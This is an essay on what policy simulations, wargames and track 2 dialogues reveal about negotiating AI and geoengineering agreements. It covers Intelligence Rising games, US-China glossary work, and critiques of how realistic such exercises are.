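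The findings come from the three lead facilitators, Shahar Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher, who also helped to create the game. A fourth co-author, Alexander Saeri, who had not facilitated any of the games, led a structured session to collect their reflections. Before the session, he gave the facilitators their own post-game notes. Each then separately listed lessons for policymakers, recurring storylines, and ways his own views had changed. The group sorted these answers into clusters on a virtual board and discussed them.

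Only 17 of the 43 games had written notes, so much of the evidence comes from memory. The facilitators report most frequencies in words such as "common" or "a handful", so readers cannot work out what share of games produced a treaty or what share of those treaties held.

### Late deals and secret defections

Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to build the most advanced AI jointly. The facilitators often saw the two governments start serious talks near the end, when one side was about to finish its system. By then there was rarely time to find terms that satisfied both. When the teams rushed to an agreement, somebody often broke it, and the game ended in cyberattacks or military conflict.

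Games went better when players recognised the danger early and built up trust over several turns before signing a treaty with strict verification. Pausing research before the top level also tended to help, though the facilitators call such caution "perhaps less realistic". Even when nobody had tried to break the treaty, the facilitators typically still rolled dice to decide the outcome, because the teams might have kept every promise and still built something unsafe.

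Under an optional rule, once the teams sign a treaty, the facilitator asks each of them in secret whether it will comply or try to defect. The more effort the teams put into verification, the harder the facilitator makes it to cheat. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* reports that at least one team with substantial research capacity usually tries.

With four parties, it takes little bad faith to produce that result. If each team cheated 16 per cent of the time, independently of the others, at least one would cheat in half of all games. Treaties would therefore fail regularly even if teams were honest most of the time. The question itself may also encourage cheating. A player can defect by whispering a word to the facilitator, while a government would have to get the plan past its lawyers and engineers and then hide it from its own press. But governments have intelligence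 services that specialise in covert work, so the rule may not exaggerate the ease of cheating by much.

Companies also undermine agreements. In one typical move, the team playing Microsoft signs a treaty promising not to advance AI capabilities until the safety research is complete, then continues in secret. Company teams spend a lot of time telling governments how important safety is, but put most of their own research into capabilities until the last moment. The facilitators say that no team with a finished top-level system ever delayed its release over safety concerns, although the facilitators explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. Many of those players were already worried about AI safety before the game. Audits might have caught some of the cheating, but players rarely made them a priority.

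American companies deceived their own government much more often than Chinese companies did. Players on the two Chinese teams tended to sit at the same table and plan their turns together, without being told to. If real companies behaved this way, China would want to know whether Washington could make American laboratories keep promises it had made for them.

Cooperation in the game usually needed a government to take charge of the companies, either by nationalising them or through a public-private partnership. China found this easier, partly because the facilitators made the American team pass extra checks, representing opposition in Congress or lawsuits, when it tried to nationalise a company. Those checks are reasonable, but they mean that the facilitators built the American team's greater difficulty into the game.

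Theft of AI secrets, including model weights, was among the most common events in the games. Surprisingly often, one bloc led in research late in a game while the other led in cyber power, and the second stole from the first. Even if the leaders pooled their cyber defences, they could still lose on a dice roll. Teams that had done well for several turns suddenly found that a rival had everything they had built.

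Theft particularly undermines agreements about risk thresholds. A country that copies a finished model does no training, so a limit on training compute would not cover it. The leading country also has less reason to pause if it fears theft, since a pause gives the thief time to catch up. Both sides could observe a strict threshold, and the agreement could still fail because it did not address securing the model weights.

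Chips also caused conflict. In around a third of the most recent games, they were the main reason for China's actions towards Taiwan, and China seized the island's chip factories by force. Such disruptions slowed AI progress without stopping it, and they reduced trust between the two sides.

The American team also faces an election every two turns, which the facilitator decides with dice after considering things like unemployment and foreign interference. According to the facilitators, a change from a Democratic to a Republican president was usually very disruptive, because the new president dropped the previous strategy and other countries could no longer rely on American agreements. They take this as a sign that much depends on political stability in the United States.

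The general point is plausible, since a treaty on AI would have to outlast several presidents. The part about parties is weaker, because the pattern may partly reflect how the players imagined a Republican president. Most of them were young, well educated and from Europe or North America. The facilitators also noticed that even American players struggled to switch between playing presidents of different parties.

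### Why the loser needs a guarantee

In quite a few games, the side in second place attacked to stop the leader from finishing, even when the leader had taken great care over safety. The facilitators explain that the losing side feared it would have to live under its rival's values permanently. A safe system did not calm that fear, because a system that reliably does what Beijing wants would not reassure Washington, and vice versa.

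This led the facilitators to think that a good outcome often requires the two sides to promise in advance that whoever wins the race will leave the other's government and values alone. Democratic and non-democratic states would both have to accept that the other kind of government may last indefinitely. The facilitators, who live in Britain and the United States and describe themselves as strongly committed to Western values, also became more willing to accept a Chinese victory if such a guarantee was in place. They would prefer that to a global catastrophe.

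Some invented numbers show how the guarantee would work. Suppose the country in second place values staying independent at 50 points and losing its independence at zero, and expects an attack on the leader to be worth 20. It attacks if it has no guarantee and waits if it has one it fully trusts. If it is unsure whether the leader will keep its word, waiting is worth 50 points multiplied by the chance that the leader does, so it waits only if that chance is above 40 per cent.

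Getting above 40 per cent may be difficult, because the winner could become too powerful for anyone to hold it to its promise of autonomy. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* suggests building the promise into the AI systems themselves and letting other countries verify it. The leader would then have to let a rival inspect its most sensitive national security project, which the facilitators describe as an unprecedented level of cooperation. It is also unclear how much independence would be enough. If China won the race and offered Western countries its systems instead of letting them build their own, those systems might come with censorship. Some governments also want things that a promise of autonomy can't give them. The facilitators mention Russia's attempts to annex territory and China's claim to Taiwan.

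A sceptic could object that the attacks happen because the game is about to end. A losing team risks nothing by gambling when the session will be over in a few minutes and no player has to live in the aftermath, whereas a real government would still have cities to protect. This objection weakens the finding but doesn't refute it. Real governments could share the fear of permanent domination that the players acted on, and governments have gone to war over smaller shifts in power.

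### The same crisis in front of many groups

RAND looks for weaknesses earlier, before any talks with a rival. The one-sided exercises about rogue AI agents and an AI-generated virus belong to its Day After AGI (artificial general intelligence) series. *Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on another part of the series and explains the common design. Each scenario is an acute crisis for American national or economic security and a sign of where AI might be heading. Someone playing the National Security Advisor leads the participants through the implications.

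These sessions could show how committees come to write the kind of instructions that Raiffa blamed for failed talks, though they cannot produce a broken treaty. The series is also better than Intelligence Rising for spotting patterns, because RAND put its virus crisis to ten separate groups. If most of them got stuck on the same question, the particular mix of people in each group would be an unlikely explanation. In Intelligence Rising, the players' moves change the course of each game, so any two failed treaties that a facilitator compares will have followed different events.

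### Three failures over geoengineering

A recent set of simulations applied the same approach to another contested technology, solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, for example by spraying particles into the stratosphere. One country could do it alone, and it might change the weather everywhere.

*Who decides?*, published in November 2026 by ARIA, the British research agency that funded the work, describes three two-day crisis simulations. Danielle Young of the University of Leeds led them with colleagues from two London universities. The 35 participants were academics, policy experts, practitioners and people from civil society. They played governments and other actors, each with its own aims and red lines, in conditions meant to resemble present-day geopolitics. They tried to agree on a framework for governing stratospheric particles but failed in all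 three simulations.

According to ARIA, strategic competition and state sovereignty drove the talks, not concern for the climate. The participants never agreed on where research ends and deployment begins, and states used the uncertainty to protect their experiments at home. The other players often overlooked the scientists, especially early on, and misinformation spread unchecked. Countries that couldn't produce or check evidence themselves could not take part on equal terms.

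The dispute over research and deployment also arises in writing rules about AI, because a company can use a powerful model internally for months before it sells access to anyone. A treaty that restricted "deployment" without defining it would leave a government as much room to protect its own laboratories as the geoengineering players found to protect their experiments.

This kind of failure also has an old precedent. Möller and Young (2026), in *Why we need to explore conflict and competition around solar geoengineering*, recall that in 1974 the Soviet Union proposed a treaty against hostile changes to the environment, which would in effect have banned solar geoengineering. The two superpowers reached an agreement by weakening the wording, as the United States insisted, and most lawyers and scholars now see the resulting convention as no legal obstacle to solar geoengineering.

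ARIA draws a hopeful lesson from the simulations, suggesting that countries could start with shared principles for research, better monitoring and more scientific expertise in places that lack it. These proposals are sensible and don't require anyone to settle who may cool the planet. But ARIA is spending £56.8 million on research into climate cooling, so it has an interest in concluding that the world needs more independent research. The simulations also ended without any agreement, so they provide no evidence that better monitoring would have produced one.

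Three failures out of three are also limited evidence. If talks of this kind succeeded half the time, three in a row would still fail one time in eight. The odds change if some of the same people took part more than once, or if the designers' scenario made success unlikely from the start.

### When the designers expect the obstacle

The last possibility is serious. Rivalry caused the failures, but the simulated world was already full of rivalry, and Young had argued for putting conflict into such scenarios. In April 2026, Möller and Young wrote that researchers should take "competition and rivalry between countries as the starting point". The conference abstract *Exploring failure and frustration* (2026), which appears to describe the same simulations, says that the organisers were looking for "potential points of failure" and did not want to push the players towards an ideal solution.

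Möller and Young have a good reply to this. Climate models that search for the best way to use geoengineering also make a bold assumption, that countries will cooperate for at least a hundred years. Members of Congress who hold hearings on geoengineering often ask whether rival powers are researching it, rather than whether it would help the climate. In interviews the essay cites, national security professionals compared the technology to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Rivalry is therefore a fair premise. An exercise that starts from it can show how rivalry wrecks a negotiation, for instance through a quarrel over the word "deployment", but not that rivalry will be the main problem, because the designers decided that beforehand.

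The organisers also answer that they left the simulation open. According to *Exploring failure and frustration*, many simulations have fixed rules and a solution for players to find. In this one, the participants worked out for themselves what was at stake and how relations between the states developed. That gives some reason to trust the details, since no rule required the players to ignore the scientists.

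Intelligence Rising has the same difficulty to a greater degree, because its rules do more to determine the outcome. Its facilitators report that governments react too late and companies outpace them. But according to *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, they also designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. They made AI progress in the game faster than they expected it to be in reality, partly to shake players' confidence. Real progress then turned out closer to the game than they had expected, which supports the game's technology tree but is not evidence about how governments negotiate.

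The facilitators designed the game, ran it, judged the players' moves and wrote the paper. They acknowledge that they pushed the story in particular directions, sometimes without meaning to. They also talked to one another regularly about their games, so their three sets of impressions are not independent. But they point out that at least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked on AI development or governance or were training to do so, which they think made the moves more realistic.

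Expert players help with realism, but many of them came from the same circles as the designers. The facilitators found groups largely by word of mouth, and all five conference games were at effective altruism meetings, where concern about AI catastrophe is widespread. Of the 35 games that were not fully remote, 34 took place in Europe or the United States and one in Singapore. So the people who shaped China's part in the recurring storylines were mostly from elsewhere, and the facilitators say that a confident portrayal may not be accurate.

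Such weaknesses are common. A review of wargames presented as analytic, published in the online defence magazine War on the Rocks, found that most had not measured statistical significance properly, dealt with bias or run enough control games for comparison. According to the review, money and time are short, and players, judges and rules all bring in variables that are hard to control, but other sciences would still not accept the small, uncontrolled runs that are normal in wargaming.

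As a remedy, the facilitators propose that other people build their own games about the future of AI and run them in other parts of the world, so that everyone can compare the lessons. An obstacle that appeared in games with different rules, designers and players would deserve more attention than one that appeared 43 times in the same game.

An easier test is possible in the meantime. The researcher Elizabeth Bartels, whose classification of policy games the facilitators cite, describes a type in which the organisers change the conditions and watch whether decisions change too. In Intelligence Rising, the facilitators could put the secret question about defection to half of the groups that sign a treaty and leave the other half to think of cheating on their own. If the groups that weren't asked kept their treaties far more often, the question would be responsible for much of the cheating.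 The designers made one large change in 2023, when they added a "policy tree" of ways to govern advanced AI. They left the games that used it out of their analysis, so nobody has yet reported whether players who had it reached more agreements.

Some comparison between different designers' exercises is already possible. The American University students in April had no dice, technology tree or invitation to cheat in secret, yet they too got stuck on verification. Teams in Intelligence Rising sign agreements and then cheat, while the students saw that danger and never signed. Both exercises ran into the problem of promises that nobody can check, which arms-control negotiators have known about for decades. The guarantee of autonomy is a newer idea, and so far it comes only from the facilitators of one game. Another group of designers, using different rules and preferably including some Chinese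 players, would need to find it too before negotiators gave it the same weight.

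## The case that the value lies in contact and training

Some organisers want an exercise to teach players the subject, show them which words they have been using differently, and introduce them to the people they may have to call in a crisis. They do not expect it to find a deal or reveal why deals fail. An exercise can achieve these aims even if its scenario never happens and its players behave nothing like real delegations. But the benefits have to last after the players go home, and there is much less evidence that they do.

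### Kelman's workshops

The idea owes most to Herbert Kelman, a social psychologist at Harvard who began bringing Israelis and Palestinians together privately in 1971. Kelman and Cohen (1976) set out the method in *The Problem-solving Workshop*. Members of two groups in conflict talk to each other directly and unofficially, while social scientists choose the setting, agenda and ground rules so that participants analyse the conflict together. Participants speak as members of their own group instead of playing a role, so the workshops are a forerunner of today's exercises rather than an early example.

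Practitioners disagree about what workshops should focus on. Rouhana, in *Interactive Conflict Resolution*, found that some work on participants' private feelings about the enemy and others on stereotypes and manners. Rouhana and Kelman, who ran workshops together, kept the discussion on what each society needed, what its leaders could not concede, and what both societies might accept. They wanted participants to get on better only because it helped that discussion.

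Kelman thought such talks could produce more durable agreements. In *Conflict Resolution and Reconciliation*, he distinguishes settling a conflict from resolving it. A settlement reflects the balance of power, and its stability ultimately depends on surveillance. Resolution adds "working trust", a practical belief that the other side also wants peace for its own reasons, so the agreement depends less on surveillance. This is attractive for AI because players often get stuck on verification. But Kelman warns that the old distrust remains underneath the new relationship and can return in full force when circumstances change. He was also writing about peoples who deny each other's identity, which is not the main dispute between Washington and Beijing.

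According to the Weatherhead Center's *In Conversation with Herbert C. Kelman*, Kelman's workshops aimed to give participants new insights and ideas, and then to carry these into political debate and decisions on both sides. Success at the first aim is much easier to observe. Tibon (2017) reports in Haaretz that Kelman held more than 60 workshops and meetings over four decades, and that one of the students at the first one, in Boston, later won a seat in Israel's parliament. Kelman told the newspaper that his work never gained the official acceptance that the Oslo negotiations did.

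He did claim to have helped those negotiations. In 1995 he argued that the workshops had prepared people to negotiate, supplied information and ideas, and made the political atmosphere more open to a new relationship. Rouhana finds "no clear empirical evidence" for these effects, and his view carries some weight because he was a colleague who had spent years on the same work.

Rouhana breaks the hoped-for effect into steps. Participants have to learn something, remember it at home, and use it in what they say and do, and their words and actions then have to change the conflict. He saw the second step fail in a workshop that brought high-ranking Israelis and Palestinians together repeatedly over several years. At each meeting there were signs that participants could not always apply earlier insights to new events, especially when relations outside the workshop had turned hostile. At home they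 heard only one side's account of each new incident, and some of the learning wore off.

### After the role-play with Green-Land and Blue-Land

The track 2 role-play about a pilot killed by a faulty algorithm had a narrower aim than Kelman's workshops. The former US official who described it to DefenseScoop wanted to take the Chinese experts "from principles to practice". One practical question was who could credibly investigate such an accident.

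The official doubted that China would let America's National Transportation Safety Board examine a Chinese accident, and thought neither country would let the other's government lead an inquiry into its military. The experts therefore worked on standards for what should happen after an accident. A country would need to convince its rival that it had found the cause and would keep the weapon out of service until it had fixed the fault. The experts had a definite problem to write rules for, whether or not a real algorithm ever kills a pilot in this way.

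Meeting face to face did not always make the participants friendlier. In one discussion of acceptable error rates, a Chinese official suggested a 75 per cent safety level. The astonished Americans asked whether he could accept a 25 per cent risk of an accident, and he asked whether that would mean one dead American. He may have been joking, but the two delegations, which both favoured "safe" weapons, had learned how little they had agreed on.

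Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, said the American and Chinese sides defined lethal autonomous weapons differently and misunderstood each other until they wrote their definitions down. When the Americans said "system", the Chinese might say "platform". If two militaries mean different things by "autonomous", an agreement to restrict autonomous weapons will not restrict the same weapons for both.

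### A glossary and a leaders' statement

The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have made definitions a larger part of their own track 2 dialogue on AI and national security. The dialogue began in October 2019 and had gone through 11 rounds by January 2025, when its members discussed it in public. The transcript, Brookings's *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025), describes in unusual detail how such a dialogue runs, though all the speakers had an interest in the dialogue's success.

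In the early rounds, each side wrote memos for the other, including on how AI systems fail. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue, thought these memos were among the most useful things it did. A military that believes the other side doesn't understand the dangers and will rush ahead has a reason to cut corners itself. A competent memo from the other side on how AI systems fail weakens that reason. The participants also kept the dialogue private for its first few years and made time for dinners and side conversations. Meserole said the personal relationships helped when the pandemic forced the meetings online.

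Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs wargaming at Stanford's Hoover Institution, brought in scenarios to get people away from their scripts. She started with simple hypotheticals, including one that combined AI with nuclear use, and found that the group could discuss it. She wrote the scenarios so that either country could have caused the accident. The American and Chinese sides took turns proposing scenarios, and each learned something from the concerns the other chose to raise. Later, when the group met in person, Americans and Chinese played on the same team and tried to stop an AI mistake from escalating a conventional war.

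Mixed teams suit this purpose well but suit few others. Their members don't have to defend a national position or refuse an offer, so the game can't show what either government would concede. Schneider said the aim was to understand the most dangerous versions of the future and find ways to avoid them, not to predict what would happen. She also valued the games for showing where the two sides disagreed or misread each other.

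A working group on terminology published the glossary in August 2024. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua said the group took encouragement from the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, which had published a joint glossary of nuclear terms in 2022 after ten years of difficult discussions. Her colleague Dong Ting explained that with a phrase like "meaningful human control", the members wanted to find one definition and also to learn why each side defined it as it did.

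Definitions could not remove every difference. The Chinese members tended to be more sceptical that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that equals or surpasses human thinking, would arrive soon. Lu Chuanying, speaking for himself, doubted that the current technical path would lead to it, while Xiao Qian described a fierce debate within China. They expressed these views in January 2025, and AI has advanced a great deal since. But the disagreement matters for a negotiation on risk thresholds, because a government that expects no dangerous model for decades has little reason to accept a limit on one.

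The most ambitious claim about the dialogue concerns nuclear weapons. In November 2024, three months after the glossary appeared, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and endorsed the principle that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. At the webinar, Colin Kahl, the head of the American delegation, said that human control of nuclear launches was an area of agreement that had "come to light" in the dialogue, and that the group was proud the presidents had endorsed it. Andrew Forrest, whose Minderoo Foundation paid for the dialogue, went further and said that the progress on nuclear weapons "came from the publication of a common glossary".

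Kahl described only the order of events, and his account is easy to accept. Forrest made a causal claim but offered no evidence for it beyond that order. Neither named an official who had used the dialogue's work or a passage in the statement that could be traced to it. Kahl's wording also suggests that the two sides discovered a view they already shared. Lu recalled that in the scenario discussions nobody wanted events to get out of control and almost everyone stressed keeping a human in the loop. The two governments could have agreed on such a widely held principle without the dialogue.

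Some influence is still plausible. Kahl had been under secretary of defense for policy in the Biden administration and could easily have talked to former colleagues. An American participant in the track 2 talks in Thailand told DefenseScoop that former officials "debrief over a beer" and hope the Chinese do the same. That participant also claimed that AI would probably not have been on the list of results from the presidents' 2023 summit in San Francisco without track 2 dialogues, because officials had to feel comfortable with such a complicated subject before recommending it to their leaders. This is also a participant's judgement, but it is more believable because experts can more easily get a subject onto an agenda than determine what two presidents say about it.

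The dialogue may have helped, but no one has shown that the glossary produced the statement. Establishing more would require an earlier draft of the statement, the briefing papers behind it, or testimony from officials on both sides about where the idea came from.

### Exercises beside official meetings in 2026

Several organisers have held exercises alongside official meetings to try to get closer to government. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) gives a reason to do so, arguing that an AI crisis could bring about lasting international rules if the people in charge have prepared for it. It recommends drafting treaty frameworks in advance so that governments could adopt them quickly. It also recommends setting up back-channels and networks of technical experts beforehand, because governments in a crisis tend to use arrangements that already exist. AI Safety Asia,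 which runs exercises, likewise says in a press release on ACN Newswire that crisis diplomacy "cannot be improvised".

The two organisations held an exercise in Geneva in July 2026, alongside the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The official meeting, on 6 and 7 July, proposed a "Dialogue of Dialogues", which would connect existing efforts to govern AI without creating a global regulator. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), published a month later, traces the proposal to the meeting's work and to expert reports. It does not mention the exercise, and the shared venue alone is not evidence that the players influenced the diplomats. Chatham House expects the proposal to do more for other countries than for the United States and China, which the proposal cannot bind.

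AI Safety Asia's next exercise is better documented. On 24 August it facilitated a session in the Chinese city of Dalian, alongside a meeting of senior officials from APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum. The Pacific Economic Cooperation Council convened the session. Writing for the Council, Luo and Miailhe (2026) report that about forty people from governments, business, universities and think tanks in a dozen economies took part. They split into two taskforces and dealt with an AI-related disruption to shipping and trade over three rounds. It was a tabletop exercise with no opposing side, and as with Green-Land and Blue-Land, the scenario did not name anyone.

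In every round, participants recorded how worried they were, how serious the economic damage looked, and how well they understood the cause. Worry and estimated damage rose sharply from the second round, while understanding stayed low until late. Luo and Miailhe conclude that governments cannot wait for a confirmed cause before they start cooperating. Participants also had no accepted way to classify an AI incident and no agreed channel for contacting one another. Both taskforces asked for such a channel, running from technical staff up to trade officials, and for a clear division of responsibility with a human in the loop.

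The missing channel is a practical lesson that people can learn even from a scenario with no predictive value. Another published finding, that ordinary efficiency-seeking, not malice, caused the disruption, is weaker because whoever wrote the scenario chose that cause.

The organisers used the results in a written contribution to APEC's policy dialogue on AI the next day, and the council's executive director briefed the senior officials' plenary while governments were preparing a leaders' document for November. This was a far shorter route to officials than Kelman had. The steps are recorded only in the organisers' own account, which establishes that officials received the findings but not whether any government acted differently as a result.

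Other events in Geneva are closer to plain training. UNICC (2026), the UN's computing centre, ran a crisis simulation on 6 May for technology and cybersecurity staff from the UN system and other international organisations, who had to cope with disruption, misinformation and legal problems. In the autumn UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, presented a French-language simulation of a UN negotiation on regulating military AI, held at the Palais des Nations. Its partners were the OIF, the organisation of French-speaking countries, and GIMUN, a student group that runs model UN conferences (UNIDIR, *Simulation ONU*, 2026). Future delegates who will work in French benefit from the practice whether or not the exercise forecasts a treaty.

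### How much players learn

The best measurements of learning come from exercises on climate change rather than AI. Rooney-Varga, Sterman and colleagues studied World Climate, a role-play of the UN climate talks, in *Combining role-play with interactive simulation to motivate informed climate action* (2018). Six delegations, including the United States, China and India, receive short briefs and negotiate over emissions, forests and money for poorer countries. A facilitator enters their pledges into a computer model, which takes about a second to show the expected warming. In the researchers' experience, the first pledges always fall short of the two-degree goal. The surprised players ask why, then negotiate again.

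The study covered 39 sessions in eight countries between 2015 and 2017, with 2,042 participants, mostly in schools and universities. The researchers compared surveys that participants filled in before and after each session, but only 42 per cent supplied a pair complete enough to use. The table gives average scores on a scale from zero to one.

| What the survey measured | Before | After | Effect size |
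|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing that humans cause climate change | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.27 |
| Knowing its effects | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.35 |
| Understanding how carbon dioxide accumulates | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Sense of urgency | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.38 |
| Hope | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| Intention to act | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.28 |

An effect size here is the average change divided by the typical spread of answers. By the study's own standard, 0.3 is small and 0.5 is medium, so these gains are mostly small. The most impressive result is in the third row. Many educated adults think that carbon dioxide in the air will stop rising once emissions stop rising, but it keeps accumulating as long as emissions exceed what forests and oceans remove. The share of participants who got this right rose from a third to a half over a session of at most three hours.

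The study had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of the role-play from that of the facilitator's slides or of answering the same questions twice. Rooney-Varga and colleagues acknowledge that the first survey may have primed people, and suggest comparing World Climate with ordinary teaching. They also found that people who started with low scores gained a lot, while those who started with high scores gained nothing. They attribute this to high scorers having no room to rise on the scale. That is surely part of the reason, but people who score unusually low on one survey also tend to score closer to average on the next, even if nothing has happened in between.

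The second survey came within days of the session and measured people's intentions rather than their later actions. Some of the researchers also helped to create World Climate. These limits don't disprove the gains, but the gains are evidence of short-term learning among people who were mostly students, and the researchers did not measure whether anyone became a better negotiator.

An AI exercise would have trouble copying the climate model's feedback on players' pledges, which is probably the part that teaches the most. The model closely reproduces past temperatures and the projections of larger models, so players can trust its results. No comparably reliable model can estimate how much safer the world becomes if two delegations set a training limit at 10²⁵ operations rather than 10²⁶, so a facilitator has to decide the result by judgment or by rolling dice.

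The study also found that people who came away with more urgency and hope intended to do more, whereas gains in knowledge had no such link. In an AI exercise, that effect could help or harm, because frightened officials might return home determined either to negotiate or to get ahead of China.

### Sympathetic players with no authority

A common complaint about this contact is that it reaches the wrong people. Those who agree to spend a weekend with the other side are usually well disposed towards it already, and they can't make commitments for their governments. Rouhana concedes much of the first point, writing that many workshop participants had begun to see the other side as human long before they came.

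World Climate offers a partial answer, because 44 per cent of the sample had to attend as part of a course or programme unrelated to climate change. They gained about as much as the volunteers. So did Americans who opposed government regulation of markets, who began with less knowledge and less concern. Evidently, a role-play can teach people who aren't already convinced. But a student who changes her mind about carbon dioxide faces no penalty for it. Rouhana describes participants who fear being called traitors if they show any understanding of the adversary, and who qualify what they learned so heavily that little of it is left.

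Organisers can choose people with more influence, and Kelman did. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue also draws on more people than attend each round. Xiao Qian said that more than 20 Chinese experts had contributed in some way, though not all of them could attend every round. A ministry could go further and send its doubters, who would be harder to teach but more credible to their colleagues afterwards.

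The lack of authority is harder to remedy, and defenders of track 2 don't entirely want to remedy it. Xiao Qian argued that scholars should prepare the ground on subjects that governments are not yet ready to discuss directly. Academics from two countries can explore a concession without either government having offered or accepted it. John Burton, whose work Kelman built on, had tried to stay closer to those in power by having decision-makers choose the participants and receive the solution. Participants chosen this way have a better chance of being heard at home, but they also have more reason to repeat the official line, the habit Schneider's scenarios were meant to break.

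Unofficial talks may reach officials anyway. The former US official who spoke to DefenseScoop assumed that somebody at every meeting had the job of collecting information on the Americans. The official didn't mind, because the Americans wanted to pass their ideas on and a report sent through Chinese intelligence would reach officials faster.

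## The case that exercises mislead about real bargaining

An exercise can reveal a workable package or a likely obstacle only if its players behave at least somewhat like governments, and critics have long doubted that they do. Three RAND researchers argued the point in internal drafts in 1964, according to a blog post, A Horse of Peas' *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007). Robert Levine criticised crisis games, while Thomas Schelling and William Jones, who had helped to develop them at RAND in the 1950s, defended them. Levine thought the argument still relevant enough to republish as *Crisis games 27 years later* (Levine, Schelling and Jones, 1991).

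Levine objected to "ersatz people" in an "ersatz history", meaning that the players differ from the officials they portray and the scenario is far removed from current events. A Horse of Peas also quotes his worry that if a reader could mistake a game result for a confirmed policy conclusion, "there is a substantial chance that it will be so ...".

### Nobody pays for failure

Players can make concessions or act aggressively without facing the consequences, such as having to defend giving away the chip controls to a congressional committee or live through the arms race that follows a broken treaty. *AI and Wargaming* (2020) uses the term "last turn effect" for end-of-game gambles like the late attacks in Intelligence Rising. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, add that games give players a strong bias towards action. Someone who has given up a weekend to play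 a minister wants to do something, while a real ministry may not act on a proposal for a year.

The lack of consequences in an exercise can make one group of players too generous and the next too reckless. Analysts could allow for players who were always too aggressive, but they don't know which way to correct errors that vary between groups.

The short time horizon of an exercise distorts decisions about betrayal most. Suppose a government gains 30 points at once by breaking a treaty, then loses 10 points in every later year because its rival cooperates less. Cheating is a mistake if the government expects to deal with that rival for more than three years. In an exercise that ends the same afternoon, a player who cheats keeps the 30 points and never takes the later losses.

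Schelling saw the lack of consequences as an advantage. In a 1987 essay, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Thomas Schelling a person cannot draw up a list of things* (2020), he wrote that players can try out policies they would not yet want to propose seriously, and can mock their own government's ideas with little risk. This helps a group think of a concession, but it provides little evidence of whether a government would make it.

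Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022) give the most developed defence of wargames in *Wargaming for International Relations research*. They argue that these exercises, which by their definition need not involve war, have high "ecological validity", meaning that people behave in them much as they would in real life. According to Tecott (2022), in *Article Review 157*, their reasons are that players become more absorbed than survey respondents, that experts resemble real decision-makers more than ordinary survey samples do, and that players interact and then face the results of their own choices.

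Jones (1985), in *On Free-Form Gaming*, warned that a team may decide differently if it knows it has only one move than if it will have to live with the result. Running several rounds and keeping the finishing time secret should reduce this problem. Reddie, Booth and colleagues (2023), in *Wargames as Data*, point out that consequences within a game matter only as much as the players care about the outcome, so a convincing story and some competition are worth the effort.

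As Tecott says, though, doing better than a survey is not enough. She finds it a leap to assume that players would think like policymakers who face the destruction of cities. The gap is probably smaller in treaty talks, because a diplomat arguing over a testing clause isn't under that kind of stress either. But the diplomat has to worry about a career, a minister and a parliament, which most exercises leave out.

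### The negotiation at home

The political scientist Robert Putnam (1988) gave the standard account of this problem in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*. A national leader negotiates at two levels at once, with foreign governments and with the people at home whose approval an agreement needs. That approval may be formal, such as a vote in the legislature, or informal, such as the cooperation of companies that have to carry it out. Putnam called the set of agreements that would win approval at home a country's "win-set". Two governments can make a lasting deal only if their win-sets overlap.

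In the invented negotiation between a leading and a following AI country, the bargaining zone contained five packages, one of which benefited both sides. If the leader's security agencies can block any easing of chip controls, only the package with a lax risk threshold remains. If the leader's legislature also refuses to ratify a lax threshold, no package remains. An exercise in which one player speaks for the whole country would still have ended in a deal.

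Even a ratified deal can fail at home. A leader might promise to exchange test results and then find that the country's AI companies refuse to hand them over. Putnam distinguished this involuntary defection from deliberate cheating, but the rival may not be able to tell the two apart.

Leaving out domestic politics can also make agreement look too hard. Putnam opened with the 1978 Bonn summit, where governments accepted economic policies they would probably not have adopted alone. They could do so because influential people in each country already wanted the policies foreigners were asking for. In AI talks, chipmakers who wanted to sell abroad might lobby the leader's government to accept the follower's demand. A student playing the leader would not face that pressure to agree.

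Designers can restore some of what exercises leave out. Hopmann did this with his foreign ministers, and the designers of Intelligence Rising did it with opposition in Congress. MIT Wargaming Lab's *Flagship Games* describes a 2025 exercise called Crisis 2030, in which private companies had their own team alongside the American, European and Russian governments. Thirty people from government, industry and universities played it over two days.

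Jones suggested subteams that play particular agencies, but he considered this only a partial remedy. No small group can reproduce what goes on inside a large organisation or show how long it takes to give advice. Organisers also cannot supply all the messages, relevant or not, that reach real officials, and players could not cope with them anyway. Each added actor also requires more guesses. If a designer adds a player for Congress without good evidence of what Congress would accept, the outcome may depend on one participant's mood.

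### An American's idea of China

When American players represent China, they may attribute their own assumptions to it. A student who thinks advanced AI is a few years away will probably play a China that is desperate to win the race, yet several of the Chinese experts in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue doubted that such AI would come soon. The American experts who played 21 other countries before the 1978 oil tanker conference had the same difficulty, but a mistake about a rival's aims does more damage than a mistake about a minor shipping nation.

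*Social Scientists and Nuclear Deterrence*, an essay in the magazine Dissent, makes a related complaint about Schelling's own experiments. It argues that his subjects were so culturally alike that he had assumed what he needed to demonstrate. Two people who grew up with the same conventions may understand each other's signals, but that is weak evidence that Washington and Moscow would.

Even players from the same country can behave differently. RAND's mathematicians and social scientists each ran political-military games in the early 1950s. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) reports that the mathematicians were quick to launch nuclear weapons, while the social scientists held back. The two divisions also had different approaches to the games, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of who was playing. But if colleagues in one American institute could get opposite results, organisers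 have little reason to assume that an American can stand in for a Chinese official.

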